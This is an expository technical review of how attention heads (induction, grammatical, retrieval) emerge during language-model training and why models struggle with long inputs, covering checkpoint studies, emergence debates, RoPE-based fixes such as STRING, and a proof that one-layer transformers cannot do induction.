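Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use them to see when a head began to match a pattern in real text, and whether the model's predictions changed at the same time. The Pythia models have an unusually detailed record, with 154 checkpoints each: one before training, ten at steps that are powers of two up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps until training ends at step 143,000, or about 300 billion tokens.

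### Induction heads and the bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gains from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Until about 2.5 billion training tokens, the difference was below 0.15. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th.

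Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models covered 1% to 2% of training. The change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve, and Olsson and colleagues called it a phase change. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the predictions that changed involved repeated tokens. The model got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

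Two things can change at the same time without one causing the other, so the team also altered the architecture. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

new key at position j = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise gain little from context, now gained much more, and deeper models improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward blocks eliminated almost all of the gain from context.

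The team didn't run this removal test on their largest models, so the evidence that induction heads account for most of the gain in those models is mainly correlational. Nearly all the models also saw the same text in the same order, which makes the agreement on timing among the 34 models less impressive than it seems. The timing of induction heads also depends on batch size and context length, so the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens isn't universal.

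### Grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, an older Google model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads attend from one word to a grammatically related word, such as from a verb to its object. To track these heads, they used the attention patterns to guess which word each word in a sentence depends on, then compared the guesses with the grammatical labels in a newspaper corpus.

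In all three training runs, the guesses improved sharply within a brief period, while the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the models began to do better on a grammar test in which they must prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one. The whole drop in loss took 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

The team then trained more models with a penalty or a reward for attention between grammatically related words. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

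| Attention to related words | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Under a constant penalty, neither sudden change clearly occurred. This is better evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because the model had all of training to find another way to handle grammar. But the penalty discourages every head from attending to the words that matter most for grammar, so some damage is likely whatever mechanism the model would have used.

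Models penalised for longer never showed the sharp rise in grammatical attention, even after the penalty on this attention ended. Chen and colleagues think these models had settled on a competing strategy, which starts to develop at around step 6,000 when the penalty is on. If so, a model can lack an attention pattern because of what it learned first, even if it trains for long enough afterwards.

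### One ability, fifty training runs

Baherwani and colleagues looked for sudden changes in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. The team used four tasks, each with a single correct next token:

- Copying: finish the second occurrence of a string of numbers.
- Repetition: complete "atten" with "tion" when "attention" has occurred earlier.
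- List continuation: give the next number in a numbered list.
- Name selection: choose "Mary" rather than "John" as the person who receives something.

An ability counted as present if the right token was the model's top prediction at the last checkpoint, and as learned at the first checkpoint where this was true. All ten runs learned copying at 160 and 410 million parameters, but only some did at smaller sizes. The step at which copying appeared varied widely between runs of the same size, though larger models learned it sooner on average. Repetition appeared early even in small models. Most runs of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, couldn't select the right name at the end of training.

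The models that never learned to copy had 70 million parameters or fewer and were trained on 300 billion tokens. That is at least about 4,300 tokens per parameter, more than 200 times the Chinchilla ratio, so they had ample text by the usual standard. Larger models learned the same pattern from the same amount of text. We don't know whether the small ones would have learned it with more training steps.

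The training step at which a model first answers correctly depends on the prompt as much as on the ability being tested. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the same task, the right answer emerged at different steps. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one point in training and when to copy at another.

### Moving attention patterns back one checkpoint

In the copying task, two of the heads that mattered most had almost uniform attention before the ability appeared. At the next checkpoint, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy. To test whether such changes cause the ability to appear, Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it, and did the following:

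1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced one head's attention pattern with the later one. The head still used its own, earlier values, and all later layers ran as usual.
3. They recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose, and repeated this for every head.
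4. They discarded heads whose only clear change was more attention to the first token from every position, since this usually means that a head is becoming inactive.
5. They ranked the remaining heads by their effect and replaced the patterns of up to 16 of them at once.

The earlier checkpoint then gave the right answer a much higher probability, recovering most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Replacing more patterns produced a larger increase, so the ability depends on several heads together. The heads' OV circuits and the feed-forward blocks were evidently almost able to produce the answer, but the heads were attending to the wrong tokens. In the name-selection task, one head first put a lot of weight on "John" and later moved most of it to "Mary".

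This is the most direct evidence from language models that attention can be the bottleneck, and it fits the results on artificial tasks, where supplying the right attention pattern removed the plateau. But the team chose the 16 heads because they raised the probability of the right answer on the same prompt, which favours a positive result. A stricter test would choose the heads on some prompts and replace their patterns on others. Results from Pythia-410M partly support the idea that this would work. The top 16 heads for two different copying prompts shared about 6 heads on average, compared with one or two expected by chance, though the overlap ranged from 2 to 10 heads between runs.

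The experiment also can't show why the heads attended to the wrong tokens. If the earlier checkpoint lacked a feature the heads need for matching, a copied attention pattern would bypass that problem too. And because the two checkpoints are usually only 1,000 steps apart, the result identifies only what was missing just before the ability appeared, and other parts of the circuit may have been missing earlier.

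Nobody has shown that the same replacement works for a rare or unreliable pattern in a model with billions of parameters.

### What varies between runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how much the emergence of abilities depends on chance. Researchers usually train one model per size, so if an ability is missing at one size and present at the next, they conclude that it requires the larger size. But suppose 30% of runs succeed at the smaller size and 60% at the larger one. A single run at each size may well show a failure followed by a success, even though the probability of success rose only gradually.

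Training many large models from scratch would be too expensive, so the team took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions.

| Share of multiple-choice data | Result across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | most runs scored near 0% |
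| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| more than 20% | all runs at about 25% or above |

Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the runs near 0% had failed to learn the answer format. With 10% multiple-choice data, the same training taught the format to only some models. When the team repeated this mixture with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, all 80 runs learned the format. A larger model or more examples can therefore make it more likely that a model learns a pattern that is rare in the training text.

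Small transformers trained from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", showed a similar split. The training examples fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. On test sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer models followed the correct rule every time, while some never did. Even when all the supporting sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one. These models trained for 600,000 steps, so too little training is unlikely to explain the failures.

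Attention heads also vary between runs, but more in their position in the network than in when they appear. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token in Pythia models tended to emerge around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, whatever the seed, though their positions differed considerably. The agreement on timing is approximate, since the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that heads that may help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words appeared at similar times in single runs of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, so a larger model doesn't learn every pattern much sooner.

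Previous-token heads may appear at a more predictable point in training than the abilities in the four tasks because attending to the previous token helps a model predict almost any text. Copying a long string needs several heads to work together, and it helps with few texts.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared models retrained with different seeds and found that heads in the middle layers differed most, especially in deeper models. The residual stream was much more consistent. Two models can therefore contain similar information even if their heads don't correspond one to one, so the lack of a matching head in a second model doesn't show that it missed the pattern. Optimising with a form of weight decay made the heads noticeably more alike.

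### Is the suddenness an artefact?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many apparent jumps in ability are a "mirage" caused by the choice of metric. Some metrics make steady progress on single tokens look like a sudden gain. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, scores 3%. At 70% per token it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%.

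The objection was originally about jumps between model sizes, but it applies equally to jumps between checkpoints. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) supports it by showing that performance improved smoothly during training on tasks where comparing finished models of different sizes had seemed to show sudden gains. However, these were average scores over many questions. If a model learns individual questions suddenly but at different times, the average still rises smoothly, just as the overall loss falls smoothly when the model learns individual tokens at different times.

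The objection is much weaker against results that don't depend on a pass mark. Olsson and colleagues measured loss and attention weights, which can both change by any amount. Chen and colleagues report that the sudden changes in BERT remain when they use continuous metrics. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring in an addition task with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and the runs still fell into separate groups of successes and failures. The Qwen2.5 runs also fell into groups by their loss on the multiple-choice questions, while their ordinary training loss was spread smoothly around a single peak.

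Baherwani and colleagues answer the objection by plotting the probability of the right token, which stays very low and then rises sharply between two checkpoints. This rules out the explanation that a small gain moved the right token from second place to first. But a plot of probability can hide early progress, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% is almost invisible even though it lowers the loss on that token by 4.6. A plot of the loss would better show whether the model had been improving before the jump.

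Attention can also turn gradual change into sudden change. Suppose a matching token competes with 1,000 others whose scores are 0. If its score rises steadily from 5 to 7 to 9, its share of the attention, or weight, goes from 13% to 52% to 89%. A researcher would see steady growth in the scores but a jump in the weights. The head copies in proportion to the weights, so the jump affects what the model predicts. It is therefore fair to say that some abilities appear suddenly, even if the parameters behind them change slowly.

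### Finding jumps inside a smooth loss curve

Most of this work starts with an ability that researchers already had in mind. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method that searches for sudden changes without naming an ability first. It follows the loss on each example separately, and then splits each change in loss according to the direction in which the parameters moved:

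change in loss ≈ Σ (b · gradient) × (b · step)

The sum runs over perpendicular directions b. The gradient is of the loss on one example, and the step is the change in all the parameters from one checkpoint to the next. The method uses directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply and adds a correction for that curvature. It then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

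The split by direction matters when one prediction depends on several skills. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their loss alone separated the digit positions, but only the split by direction also revealed a group of examples that involve carrying. Predicting a digit that needs a carry depends on both carrying and adding the digits in that position, so its ordinary loss curve mixes the two skills.

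Kangaslahti and colleagues also found interpretable groups in a model trained on English text. The method can detect sudden changes late in training, when the overall loss curve looks flat. But it identifies directions in the space of all parameters, so it would take a further experiment to tell whether attention heads are responsible for a particular change.

### Heads that form early and change later

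Larger models have fewer independent runs to compare. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined up to ten checkpoints of each of three models that use about one billion parameters per token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. Xu also counted attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever the text contains.

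| Model | Training tokens | At least three induction heads by | Half of all heads are sinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 20 billion | 419 billion |

The times are upper limits, because the checkpoints are far apart. In Pythia 1B, the strongest induction head attended to the right token 4 times as strongly as to others after 1.1 billion training tokens, and 172 times as strongly at the next checkpoint, after 6.3 billion. This is compatible with the window that Olsson and colleagues found. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier. All three models had induction heads at or near the Chinchilla amount of training, which is about 20 billion tokens for a billion parameters.

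The same Pythia head had begun to change earlier. By 0.5 billion tokens, its outputs varied along about 27 directions instead of 3, although it didn't yet attend to the right tokens. Xu found a rise in this variety before or at the same checkpoint for every induction head examined. The rise indicates that a head is specialising but not what the head will do, so it can't be used to predict which patterns a model will learn.

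Sinks spread later, and differently in each model. In OLMo 1B, they made up 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next checkpoint, at 264 billion. In Pythia and OLMoE, the share rose gradually. Sinks never appeared in the first two layers of any of the three models.

The set of induction heads also changed. Only about a third of the heads that were in either the first set or the final one were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end of training. In OLMo, heads joined the set but none left it.

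To test whether the former induction heads still contributed to induction, Xu zeroed their output in the finished models and measured accuracy on artificial repeated text. In Pythia, where these heads had become sinks, accuracy didn't fall. In OLMoE, one former induction head now attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token rather than to the token after it. This head still helped with induction, since zeroing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss given that the finished models scored only about 4% to 5% on this test.

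Each model was trained only once, so what happened to individual heads may be due to chance. The turnover in all three models is still a reason not to treat a count of heads as a measure of ability. A model can keep an ability while the heads that produce it change, and some heads contribute without meeting the definition.

### Retrieval heads in OLMo-2

The most striking late change is in OLMo-2-7B. Bayram counted its retrieval heads at 45 checkpoints between 84 billion and 3,859 billion tokens. The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold to a plateau of 300 to 449.

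At 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla amount for a model with 7 billion parameters is 140 billion tokens, so the rise came at about 14 times that amount. If the count reflects the model's ability to retrieve, a developer could stop at ten times the Chinchilla amount, consider the model thoroughly trained, and still miss most of the heads that would have formed later. This would strongly support the idea that too little training leaves long-distance patterns unlearned, and it would mean that even an amount most people would call generous can be too little.

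But the count may not reflect that ability. In the finished model, Bayram detected only 81 to 95 retrieval heads, depending on the run. That is about as many as before the rise, and these heads were enough for perfect recall on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The detector may be one cause, since the count varies with the text lengths and the threshold, and the list of settings for each count leaves out the checkpoint experiment. Later training could also be a cause, because the 45 checkpoints all come from the first stage of pretraining, and the finished model went through a further stage that may have changed the heads.

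The plateau is also hard to interpret. OLMo-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so 300 to 449 would be 29% to 44% of them, whereas Wu and colleagues found 3% to 6% in other models with a stricter detector. The count also fell briefly to 112 at around step 700,000 before recovering. The "mirage" objection also applies to any count of heads above a threshold. If many heads score just below 0.1, a small increase in all their scores can triple the count without much change in how the model retrieves.

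Bayram describes retrieval heads as absent at the start of training and forming abruptly late on. Their number does rise late, but about 100 were already there at the earliest checkpoints. At 84 billion tokens, the model had seen 12 tokens per parameter, which is less than the Chinchilla ratio. The checkpoints show that the first retrieval heads formed early, but they can't show when.

These results come from one training run, and Bayram notes that the timing may depend on its data mixture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The published results don't include recall at each checkpoint. Running the needle test just before and just after 2,014 billion tokens, on texts long enough that the model sometimes fails, would show whether retrieval improved when the count rose.

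## How released models handle long inputs

Tests of a model's answers give a more direct measure of how well it uses distant text, which its number of retrieval heads doesn't show. Many released models do worse on these tests as the input grows. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a 2025 study of 18 models, found that reliability fell with input length even on simple tasks such as reproducing a string of repeated words. One explanation is that long distances are rare in training. If so, a model trained on trillions of tokens could still be under-trained on long distances.

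### Why long distances are rare in training

Suppose one document fills a training window of L tokens. It contains L − 1 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that is L − 1 tokens apart, the first and the last. In general, a distance of i tokens occurs L − i times. Adding up all distances of at least d gives about (L − d)²/2 pairs out of L²/2, so

share of pairs at least d apart = ((L − d) / L)²

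Whatever the window length, 25% of token pairs are at least half a window apart, and about 6% are at least three quarters of a window apart.

Short documents make the imbalance worse, because a document of 500 tokens contains no distance above 499. If document lengths were spread evenly between zero and L, the exponent would be 3 instead of 2, and the shares would be 12.5% and 1.6%. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, measured the shares in SlimPajama, a public training corpus, with a window of 2,048 tokens. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20%, and those of 1,536 or more less than 5%. These figures are only a little below those for full windows, so most of the imbalance comes from the window rather than short documents. Distances in a window of 128,000 tokens would probably be more uneven, because few natural documents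 are long enough to fill it.

Distant pairs of tokens are numerous even though they are a small share of all pairs. A full window of 2,048 tokens contains about 131,000 pairs that are at least 1,536 tokens apart, and a trillion tokens would fill almost 500 million such windows. But the tokens in most of these pairs are unrelated, so the count overstates how often a model can learn something from distant text.

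### Usable length grows with exposure

To test whether exposure matters, An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of SlimPajama, one with a window of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens of training, they hid four six-digit numbers in essays and asked the model to list them. They lengthened the text in steps of 128 tokens until the model found fewer than two of the numbers, and took the longest text before that as its usable length.

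Both models began to find the numbers after about 50 billion tokens and reached a usable length of 1,024 after about 300 billion. The model with the longer window reached 1,400 after 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion, 2.5 times as many. In full windows, a distance of 1,400 occurs 2.1 times as often per training token with the 4,096-token window as with the shorter one, so the delay is roughly as expected if progress depends on the number of exposures. When the models reached a usable length of 1,280, each had trained on about 100 billion examples of that distance.

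The evidence is limited to one run per window length, and a longer window also gives a model more complete documents. But two public checkpoints of another small model, TinyLlama 1.1B, suggest the same conclusion. With a full window of 2,048 tokens, its accuracy on the four numbers was 38.0% after one trillion tokens and 69.8% after three trillion. The model still had a lot to learn about distances within its window after one trillion tokens, which is about 900 per parameter, or 45 times the Chinchilla ratio.

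### Replacing rare distances with common ones

If a model handles rare distances badly, it might do better when the attention calculation uses a more common distance instead. An and colleagues' method, STRING, does this while the model is running and changes none of its weights. For tokens less than S apart, RoPE uses the true distance d. For all others, it uses

d′ = d − S + W

where S is usually a third of the window and W is 128. The constant W keeps the nearest tokens closer than any shifted ones. In a model with a window of 128,000 tokens, S is about 43,000, so the model treats a token 100,000 positions back as if it were about 57,000 back. The largest third of the distances is no longer in use. The text itself stays the same, and so does the number of tokens that compete for attention.

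The table compares the models with and without the shift. RULER is a set of 13 artificial tasks, most involving retrieval, and InfiniteBench has more varied tasks, such as summarising novels and debugging code.

| Model | Test and length | Original | With STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | four numbers, 2K | 69.8 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | four numbers, 8K | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | four numbers, 128K | 66.0 | 95.2 |
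| Llama 3.1 8B | RULER, 128K | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | RULER, 128K | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | RULER, 128K | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | InfiniteBench, up to 128K | 46.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | InfiniteBench, up to 128K | 45.3 | 56.9 |

These gains point to under-trained positions because nothing else about the model changed. It must already have been able to recognise and copy the numbers, since it could do both as soon as RoPE used a different distance. In all 13 open models that An and colleagues tested, most errors involved numbers in the first third of the text, farthest from the question, which is where under-trained positions would be expected to cause failures.

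The gains are uneven, though. About 8 of the 12 points that Llama 3.1 70B gained on InfiniteBench came from a single task, looking up a value by its key, where accuracy rose from 2% to 76%. Llama 3 8B handled its full 8,000-token window without modification, even though its longest distances make up the same small share of a full window as any other model's, so a small share doesn't guarantee failure. The number of times a model saw those distances in training is a better candidate explanation, but An and colleagues couldn't count them for the Llama models because Meta hasn't published the mix of document lengths.

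The shift replaces a rare distance with a common one, but it also replaces a long distance with a shorter one. It would therefore also help if RoPE works less well at long range no matter how much a model trains.

### The same method on newer models

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) tested STRING on four newer models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The results on RULER were mixed. With inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, STRING raised Granite 3.3 8B's score for finding one key among many similar ones from 66.0 to 73.5, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B-1M's score for listing all the values stored under one key from 83.5 to 76.6.

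STRING raised all four models' scores on NoLiMa, by 5 to 7 points on average. In this test, the question and the needle share almost no words, so a head can't find the answer by matching words. *HeadMem* (2026) explains that the needle answers the question only through a latent association. For example, the text might mention that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who has been to France.

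The result for Qwen2.5-7B-1M is hard to explain by rare distances. The model accepts about a million tokens, so distances of 32,000 tokens, about 3% of its window, should be common in any text that fills it. Yet its NoLiMa score fell from 36.7 at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 at 32,000, and STRING raised the score at 32,000 to 26.7. The model's training may have included few texts that long. If it included many, at least part of the gain must come from shortening the distance rather than from avoiding a rare one.

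### How the strongest models of 2026 score

In 2024, Llama 3.1 70B could use only about 64,000 tokens of its 128,000-token context window by RULER's standard, which requires a model to score higher than Llama 2 does at 4,000 tokens. The strongest models now accept a million tokens or more, and the best of them make few errors even near that limit.

The clearest comparison comes from the eight-needle version of MRCR, an OpenAI test. The model reads a long conversation containing eight nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. The Claude scores below are from Anthropic's documentation, as listed by the technology site All Things How. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives the scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rest. The Claude and Gemini scores are for 256,000 or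 one million tokens, while each GPT score covers a range, either 256,000 to 512,000 tokens or 512,000 to one million.

| Model | From 256K | Up to 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

OpenAI's best score on the longest inputs rose from 36.6% in March to 96.3% in September. A transformer can therefore learn to use text hundreds of thousands of tokens back, whatever made this hard for earlier models. But this ability doesn't always improve when others do. Claude Opus 4.7 got less than half its predecessor's score on million-token inputs, even though its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%.

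Finding distant text is also easier than combining many pieces of it. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between the nodes of a network. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it had to name the nodes that link directly to a given one, and 79.4 when it had to follow links outward from a node step by step. The relevant links can be anywhere in the input in both tasks, so the difference probably comes from the number of steps rather than distance.

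Newer architectures can handle longer inputs. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% on the RULER benchmark at four million tokens for a model that attends to only a small selection of tokens. The model scored 84.5% on AA-LCR, which *You don't need long context* (2026) describes as 100 questions that require reasoning across about 100,000 tokens of real documents. It scored 68% on LongBench v2, a harder set of 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to two million words.

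The strongest models have been tested less often on questions that share no words with the passage they ask about. OpenAI's long-context results for GPT-6 Astra come only from the eight-needle test, in which the final question repeats the wording of the earlier requests, so induction heads have words to match. The NoLiMa scores above come from much smaller models, so they don't show how the strongest models would do without shared words.

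### What long-context training changed

Developers usually train a model on short windows first and longer ones later. Meta extended Llama 3's window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion training tokens. It considered a stage successful once the model had recovered its performance on short texts and could solve needle-in-a-haystack tests at the new length.

This training clearly had a large effect, because models usually break down beyond the longest distance they have seen. It was incomplete in Llama 3.1 8B, which found the four numbers in only 66% of tests at 128,000 tokens. STRING raised this to 95% without further training, so the missing part was probably small. The model needed only a way to use its existing number-finding heads at long range, which fits Wu and colleagues' results for Llama 2.

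Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the progress in 2026 came from the same kind of training. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many long texts they train on, and they change the architecture, the data and the later training stages between versions. The drop in Claude Opus 4.7 could come from any of these changes.

### Distances the model has never seen

A distance that never occurs in training is the extreme case of a rare one, but models seem to fail differently on it. *LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied Llama 2, which was trained on windows of 4,096 tokens. On scientific papers, the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 3.8 at 4,000 tokens and about 8,500 at 8,000, roughly as bad as guessing among 8,500 equally likely tokens. Its attention scores also became much larger than any it had produced within its training length.

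Han and colleagues restored the perplexity to 3.3 without training by letting each token attend only to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent 4,096. They also capped the distance to the first few tokens at 4,096. This restored fluency but not retrieval, because the model could no longer attend to most of the text. To find a number hidden in the text, the model needed an extra rule that let heads also attend to the five highest-scoring tokens in the middle.

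Distances unseen in training therefore explain why a model collapses beyond its window, but not why Llama 3.1 misses some numbers within it. They also don't always cause a collapse. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) describes a model that trained mostly on million-token inputs and found single needles almost perfectly in inputs of 12 million tokens. Subquadratic attributes this to choosing tokens by their content instead of by fixed positions.

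### Attention spread over too many tokens

Longer inputs also contain more tokens that compete for attention, which raises the score a match needs. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a general formula for the score s at which one relevant token receives a share p of the attention among N tokens:

s ≈ ln N + ln M + ln(p / (1 − p))

Here M is the average of e raised to the irrelevant tokens' scores. If those scores follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2, the relevant token needs a score 2 points higher than if they were all zero, because a few irrelevant tokens score high by chance.

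This is a real difficulty, but the calculation shows only how large the gap must be, not that training fails to produce it. GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that training can. Dilution also can't fully explain the older models' results, because STRING improved those results while the number of competing tokens stayed the same. Dilution and unfamiliar distances may well have a combined effect. If an unfamiliar distance lowers a token's score by a few points, the head may still find it among 4,000 tokens but lose it among 128,000.

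### Limits of rotary position embedding

Retrieval at long range depends mostly on RoPE's slow-rotating pairs. Zhang and colleagues calculate how many pairs remain useful at a given distance. Once a pair has made a full turn, its contribution no longer changes consistently with distance. For heads with 64 pairs and the settings of Qwen2.5-7B-1M, about 53 pairs are still in their first turn at 100 tokens, about 30 at 32,000 and, by the same formula, only about 16 at a million. More training on long texts wouldn't change these numbers, although it could teach a head to rely on the remaining pairs.

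To test whether this decay matters, Zhang and colleagues marked the sentence that contained the answer and, only in the fast pairs, counted each irrelevant token as less than one position. This brought the sentence closer to the question without changing the weights or the text, and Qwen2.5-7B-1M's average NoLiMa score rose from 28.5 to 47.3.

The test doesn't isolate distance, however. Squeezing the irrelevant tokens together also blurs their order, which may make them less distracting. The correction raised accuracy by 17.6 to 21.2 points at every length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but accuracy still fell by about 20 points between the shortest and longest texts, much as it did without the correction. If decay at long range caused the decline, correcting it should have helped much more at 32,000 tokens than at 4,000.

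A more drastic option is to remove RoPE. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) does this after pretraining, in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The modified models matched the originals on ordinary benchmarks. Position information may therefore matter more while a model is learning than afterwards, though this evidence comes from small models.

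### A flawed proof of under-training

Mohsin and colleagues also present what they call a "positional undertraining" lemma, which would turn the scarcity of long distances into a mathematical limit. It concerns the attention that a token at position i pays to an earlier token at position j. Let p(j) be the probability that a training example produces any gradient through this pair. If the gradients have an upper limit, they argue, then after T steps of size η

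change in attention ≤ K · η · T · p(j)

where K is a constant. A pair that rarely contributes would therefore keep almost the same attention weight as before training.

The lemma treats position as distance. It assumes that p(j) approaches zero as j approaches the end of the window, but for a token near the end, the positions there are the closest ones.

The proof also leaves out all gradients from other pairs of tokens. A head uses the same query and key matrices for every pair, so training on nearby tokens also changes the attention scores between distant ones. With RoPE, no parameter is specific to a single distance. The argument would work better for older models that learn a separate vector for each position, because the vectors for late positions receive few updates.

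Even if the bound were correct, it wouldn't establish a permanent limit. It grows with the number of training steps, so for any distance that occurs at all, enough training would make it too loose to rule anything out. An upper bound on how far attention can move for one pair also doesn't prove that it moves further for another. The experiments by An and colleagues are much better evidence that rare distances matter.

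### Which step failed

When a model gives a wrong answer about a long text, any of several steps may have failed, and a benchmark score doesn't distinguish between them. An early layer may not have represented the relevant passage in a usable way. An attention head may have given the passage too low a score, or a high score that other tokens outweighed in the softmax. The head may have attended to the right place but copied too little, or later layers may not have used what it copied.

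Some tests narrow down where a model went wrong. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a version of NoLiMa in which models must cite the sentence that supports their answer, on texts of up to a million characters. A model that cites the right sentence but answers wrongly probably found the evidence and failed to use it. If it cites the wrong sentence, the failure could lie in the representation, the score or the softmax.

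Zhang and colleagues' experiments give a more specific clue because they also use the model's internal attention scores. A second version of their method looks for the relevant sentences without having them marked by hand. The model first reads the text normally, and the method ranks the sentences by the attention scores that a few selected heads give them before the softmax. It then moves the top-ranked sentences closer. This way, Qwen2.5-7B-1M averaged 46.1 on NoLiMa, almost as much as the 47.3 it reached with sentences marked by hand. For many questions that the model originally got wrong, some of its heads must therefore have already scored the right sentence near the top, and the failure was in a later step or in other heads. At 32,000 tokens the ranking became less reliable, and the gap between the two versions grew to 5.7 points.

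Such experiments need access to a model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for Claude Opus 4.7. They therefore can't tell whether its heads stopped finding the earlier replies in the eight-needle test or found all eight but picked the wrong one.

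## Missed patterns that longer training does not fix

A model's architecture can affect which patterns it learns, not just how soon it learns them. For example, a small model with a single attention layer can't do induction reliably on long texts, however long it trains.

### What one attention layer cannot do

An induction head needs keys that contain the previous token, which only an earlier layer can put there. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this observation into a proof. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads, m entries per vector and p bits per entry. If it gives the right answer for every sequence of n tokens, then

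h · m · p ≥ c · n

where c is a constant. The layer therefore has to grow in proportion to the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and entries is enough, and only the precision p has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of n.

The proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has k random bits, and Bob wants one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, so any message that lets Bob recover it must contain at least k bits. They arrange their information as one sequence:

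e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₖ fₖ ?

The f tokens are Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark in the e position just before the bit he wants and fills the other e positions with zeros. An induction head at the final question mark would find the earlier question mark and return the bit after it.

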